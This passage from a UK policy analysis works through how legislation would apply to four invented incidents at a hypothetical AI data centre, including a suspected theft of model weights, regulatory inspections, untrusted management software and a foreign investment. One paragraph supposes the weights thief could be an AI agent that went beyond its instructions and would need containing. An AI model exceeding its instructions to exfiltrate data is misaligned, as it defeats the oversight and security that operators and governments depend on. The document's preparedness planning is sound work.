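The threat of disconnection also puts financial pressure on the provider. If the chips rent for £2 an hour each, a day without power costs it about £1.4 million in income. A company facing that loss will answer the government's questions quickly. But ministers couldn't lawfully cut the power just to make the developer hand over its model, because a direction under clause 43 must aim to reduce the security risk that justified it, though this interpretation is untested.

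### Securing the weights or obtaining them

A power to secure a system is different from a power to obtain what is in it. If a minister orders the developer to replace its keys, the developer creates new ones, encrypts the weights again and tells the government only that it has finished. A thief with an old key can then no longer unlock the copy in the building. An order to hand over the new keys, however, would give the government the means to read the weights.

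Clause 43 clearly allows the first order. It probably doesn't allow the second, because giving officials a key adds another place someone could steal it from, though this reading is untested.

Sometimes officials may only want to know whether a company is telling the truth, for example about which model it is running. Attestation could help, since it can prove what software is on a machine without revealing the data. In his October 2026 statement, Narayan told MPs that reducing AI risks might increasingly depend on independent verification of companies' claims about how they develop and operate their systems, and that the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help. *TEE.fail* is a reason for caution, because the same forged signatures could fool both the developer and an inspector who relied on attestation.

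The state has separate powers, each with its own legal tests, to issue surveillance warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, serve notices requiring disclosure of encryption keys under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 and make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Some of these could reach content that the powers in this case can't.

### Event one: a suspected theft of the weights

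At 9 am on a Monday, the cloud provider notices that about two terabytes of data went from the site to an unrecognised address overnight. The site's connection can carry 400 gigabits per second, so the transfer could have taken as little as 40 seconds.

To judge the danger, the government needs to know how the thief copied the model. The most useful evidence, the developer's records of when the encryption key was used, is in California. The thief probably has a working model if the copy came from the memory of a running server, but has only two terabytes of encrypted data if it came from the drives and the records show no unexplained use of the key.

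The provider must send the Information Commission a first notice by 9 am on Tuesday and a full report by 9 am on Thursday if the theft is a significant incident and if renting a fixed set of chips to one customer counts as cloud computing, which is untested. The developer probably has the same duty because it sells access to its model in Britain, though this is also untested. Its deadlines would run from when it learns of the theft.

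It is less clear whether the operator would have to report the theft, since its doors, cameras and cooling all worked normally. The government's factsheet on data centres lists three kinds of incident that operators should report: those affecting the operator's systems, those affecting the continuity of its service, and "any other incidents" with a significant impact in the UK. An operator that heard about the theft might have to report it under the third category, but this is untested. The government plans to define "significant" impact in later regulations, and it would help if those regulations dealt with thefts from tenants.

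If the theft creates a risk to national security, a minister can use clause 43 without waiting for any of these reports. The minister could direct the cloud provider to disconnect the affected racks, save the access records and cancel stolen passwords. If the developer is a regulated company, the minister could also direct it to replace its keys, though this is untested.

The provider may be able to limit the racks' outgoing traffic instead of disconnecting them completely. At 100 megabits per second, copying the weights again would take about 44 hours, long enough for someone to notice. Text answers need much less capacity than a copy of the model, so many customers could continue to use the model.

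An order to stop outgoing traffic could take effect immediately, but officials would probably need several hours to gather evidence and draft the order. A willing provider would disconnect the racks after a phone call from the NCSC, so the formal power is mainly useful if the provider hesitates or wants an order to show its customer.

The minister could also use an information notice under clause 46 to get the developer's access records and a digital fingerprint of the model. The notice probably would not reach the model's weights, but this is untested.

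None of these orders would bring back a copy that had already left the country. If the thief offered the model to the public on a foreign website, a direction to the data centre would not stop people in Britain from using it. In September 2026 Howse reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Such a power might make the stolen model harder to reach, though it couldn't erase copies that people had already downloaded.

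The culprit might also be an AI agent that went beyond its instructions, in which case officials would have to contain the agent as well as investigate the theft. Narayan said in October that the government was working with the NCSC, DCMS and the AI Security Institute to develop plans for serious harm caused by AI agents. In this case the plan would need to specify who contacts the provider first, because four organisations asking for the same records at once would slow everyone down.

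### Event two: a routine Ofcom inspection

In April, Ofcom sends two inspectors to check whether the operator is meeting its security duties. Nothing has gone wrong, and the operator has had a few weeks' notice.

Under regulation 16, the inspectors can test the door passes, interview the guards and examine the cooling controls. According to the government's factsheet, a statutory code of practice will guide these assessments, and Ofcom can direct interim security measures and impose daily fines for continuing breaches. If the inspectors found the cooling controls open to the internet, Ofcom could therefore require a temporary fix before finishing the case.

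The inspectors can learn something about the AI without touching a server, because the operator records how much electricity each hall uses. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a 2025 paper, Esha Choukse and colleagues explain that the chips in a large training run calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power demand rises and falls together. The load from a model answering customers' questions instead follows the customers' daily habits and is higher in the afternoon than at 4 am.

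Ofcom has a good reason to ask for these readings because sudden swings in demand can strain backup equipment. The same readings might show that the developer had started training a new model when everyone thought it was only running an old one, but they couldn't show what the new model was for. It is doubtful that Ofcom could demand the readings solely to find out what the tenant was doing, though this hasn't been tested.

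The inspectors can look at the racks but probably can't open or remove anything. The Information Commission has a better claim to check the machines if the provider's service is within its remit. Neither interpretation has been tested. The Commission could ask who can log in from Seattle, whether the provider has switched on confidential computing and how quickly it cancels a former employee's access.

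Two regulators would therefore each examine part of the same building. In UK Parliament's August list of amendments, Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Birt each proposed a version of an Office for Cyber Resilience, which would replace all the regulators under the Bill. A single team could then have followed an intruder's route from the front door to the server. The new office would still have had to build expertise in every sector from water to AI chips, and Clement-Jones's version required ministers to explain how it would do so before it started work. The proposals were for the Lords' Grand Committee, where the government could block them.

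Another of Clement-Jones's amendments would have shortened some inspections. A company that met a recognised security standard would have been presumed to meet the matching legal duty, unless the regulator had reasonable grounds to think otherwise. The presumption would have covered only the systems within the standard's scope. If an operator's certificate covered only its office network, inspectors would still have had to check the cooling controls.

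### Event three: a minister's concern about remote management software

The provider's engineers in Seattle control the servers through software from Northgate Systems, an invented company based in a country that the British government distrusts. Each server contains a small separate computer that stays on when the server is off. Northgate's software communicates with these computers and can restart a server or replace the programs that start it up. There is no sign that anyone has misused the software.

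Because nothing has gone wrong, the natural choice is a vendor-related direction to the cloud provider. The provider would most likely object that renting chips to one developer isn't connected with any essential activity. That objection is weak if British hospitals or energy companies rely on the model, though the point is untested. If investigators later found a hidden way into the software, ministers could also use clause 43.

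Someone who controlled Northgate's software could switch off all 28,800 chips. Confidential computing, if it works properly, should stop them from reading the weights, but without it they could install altered programs and copy the weights from memory. An order to turn on confidential computing might therefore prevent theft of the weights, but it would not prevent a sudden shutdown.

Within days, the provider could block Northgate's access and start testing its updates, which would reduce both risks. Removing the software from all 7,200 servers would take 12 weeks if the provider could safely convert 600 a week.

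Many of the machines that run the software are in Seattle. The direction could cover them too, but checking that the provider had obeyed would be harder. A British inspector could examine the small computers in England to see what they were connected to, but would need the provider's cooperation to see anything in Seattle.

If the operator uses Northgate's software for its cooling system, the order to the provider doesn't cover that use, so the minister would have to direct the operator separately. Neither order would give the minister the model weights, which have nothing to do with whether the software is trustworthy.

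Peers proposed other ways to deal with a company like Northgate. Lord Birt wanted a register of software firms permitted to supply essential services, according to UK Parliament's August list. Registered firms would have to certify their products as safe and tell affected customers about a new vulnerability within 24 hours. This would help when a firm is honest, but a firm working for a hostile state could falsely certify its products.

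Clement-Jones, worried about regulating too many software firms, proposed that selling and supporting software should not count as a managed service unless the supplier had continuing "privileged access" to the customer's systems. The term covered the ability to change settings, install software or exercise administrative control. If Northgate's support staff can log in and restart servers, the firm has this access and would not have been exempt. This test is sensible because the danger comes from what the firm's staff can do to the servers.

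### Event four: a Gulf fund buys 30% of the operator

The fund has no stake in the operator and wants to buy 30% of its shares, which carry 30% of the votes. This passes the 25% threshold in the NSI Act, so under the planned rules the fund needs approval before it completes the purchase. An official would look at the fund's investors and its connections with foreign governments, and would have to work out what a 30% shareholder could do to a data centre whose machines belong to someone else.

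With 30% of the votes, the fund could block special resolutions, which need a 75% majority and cover matters such as changing the company's constitution. It couldn't appoint the whole board or give orders to the staff. It wouldn't own any part of the chips or the model, or have a key to the weights. On paper, the purchase would give it a share of the profits and some influence over the company that controls the doors, the power and the cables.

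That influence could still matter, because the fund might ask for a board seat, and its director could then see the floor plans and customer list. If the fund's engineers could visit the halls, they would have the physical access that an attack like *TEE.fail* requires, though they would still need administrative control of a server. The minister should therefore ask the provider who can get near the machines and where the developer keeps its keys. The NSI Act's information powers allow this if the questions are proportionate.

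The process would typically take a little over eight weeks if the minister clears the deal at the end of screening, or about 25 weeks if there is a final order. Neither side has an urgent need to move faster, because the fund can't complete its purchase in the meantime.

The most likely outcome is approval, perhaps with conditions. A final order could keep the fund's staff out of the halls and leave control of the main switches and cables with government-approved staff. The order would go to the fund and the operator.

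The minister couldn't use the review to get the weights, because the purchase doesn't give the fund a copy and a government copy wouldn't reduce any risk from the sale. This argument is untested. The minister also couldn't use the review to stop the developer from running a dangerous model, because the model would be just as dangerous if the British shareholders kept their shares.

If the fund later wanted the model rather than the building, it would have to deal with the American developer. A licence that included a copy of the weights would probably give ministers another chance to intervene because the developer has British customers, though this is untested.

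### The powers by layer

The table applies the assumed 2028 rules to the invented site. "Inspection" means the regulators' powers under the NIS Regulations, and "directions" means ministers' powers under Part 4 of the Bill.

| Layer | Inspection | Directions | NSI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Ofcom can enter, run tests and examine the operator's systems | Ministers can order the operator to secure or isolate its systems, or stop using a supplier | Ministers can review a purchase of the operator or the building |
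| Chips | Ofcom can look but probably not open or remove them (untested); the Information Commission can check those behind a regulated cloud service (untested) | Ministers can order the cloud provider to disconnect racks or stop using a supplier's chips, if the chips are connected with an essential activity (untested) | Ministers can review a purchase or lease, but nobody has to notify them |
| Weights | Regulators can check how a regulated company protects them but probably can't take a copy (untested) | Ministers can order encryption, new keys or tighter access, but probably not a handover (untested) | Ministers can probably review a licence that includes a copy (untested) |
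| Running workloads | Regulators can see power readings and access records, but probably not customers' questions or the model's answers (untested) | Ministers can stop a workload that is part of a compromise (untested), but not one that is dangerous for other reasons (untested) | Ministers have no power over the workload itself, though renting the chips may be a trigger event (untested) |
| Ownership | Ofcom can require the names of the operator's directors | Ministers can't order a sale (untested), but might order a tenant to leave a distrusted owner's building (untested) | Ministers can impose conditions, block a purchase or force a sale after a trigger event |
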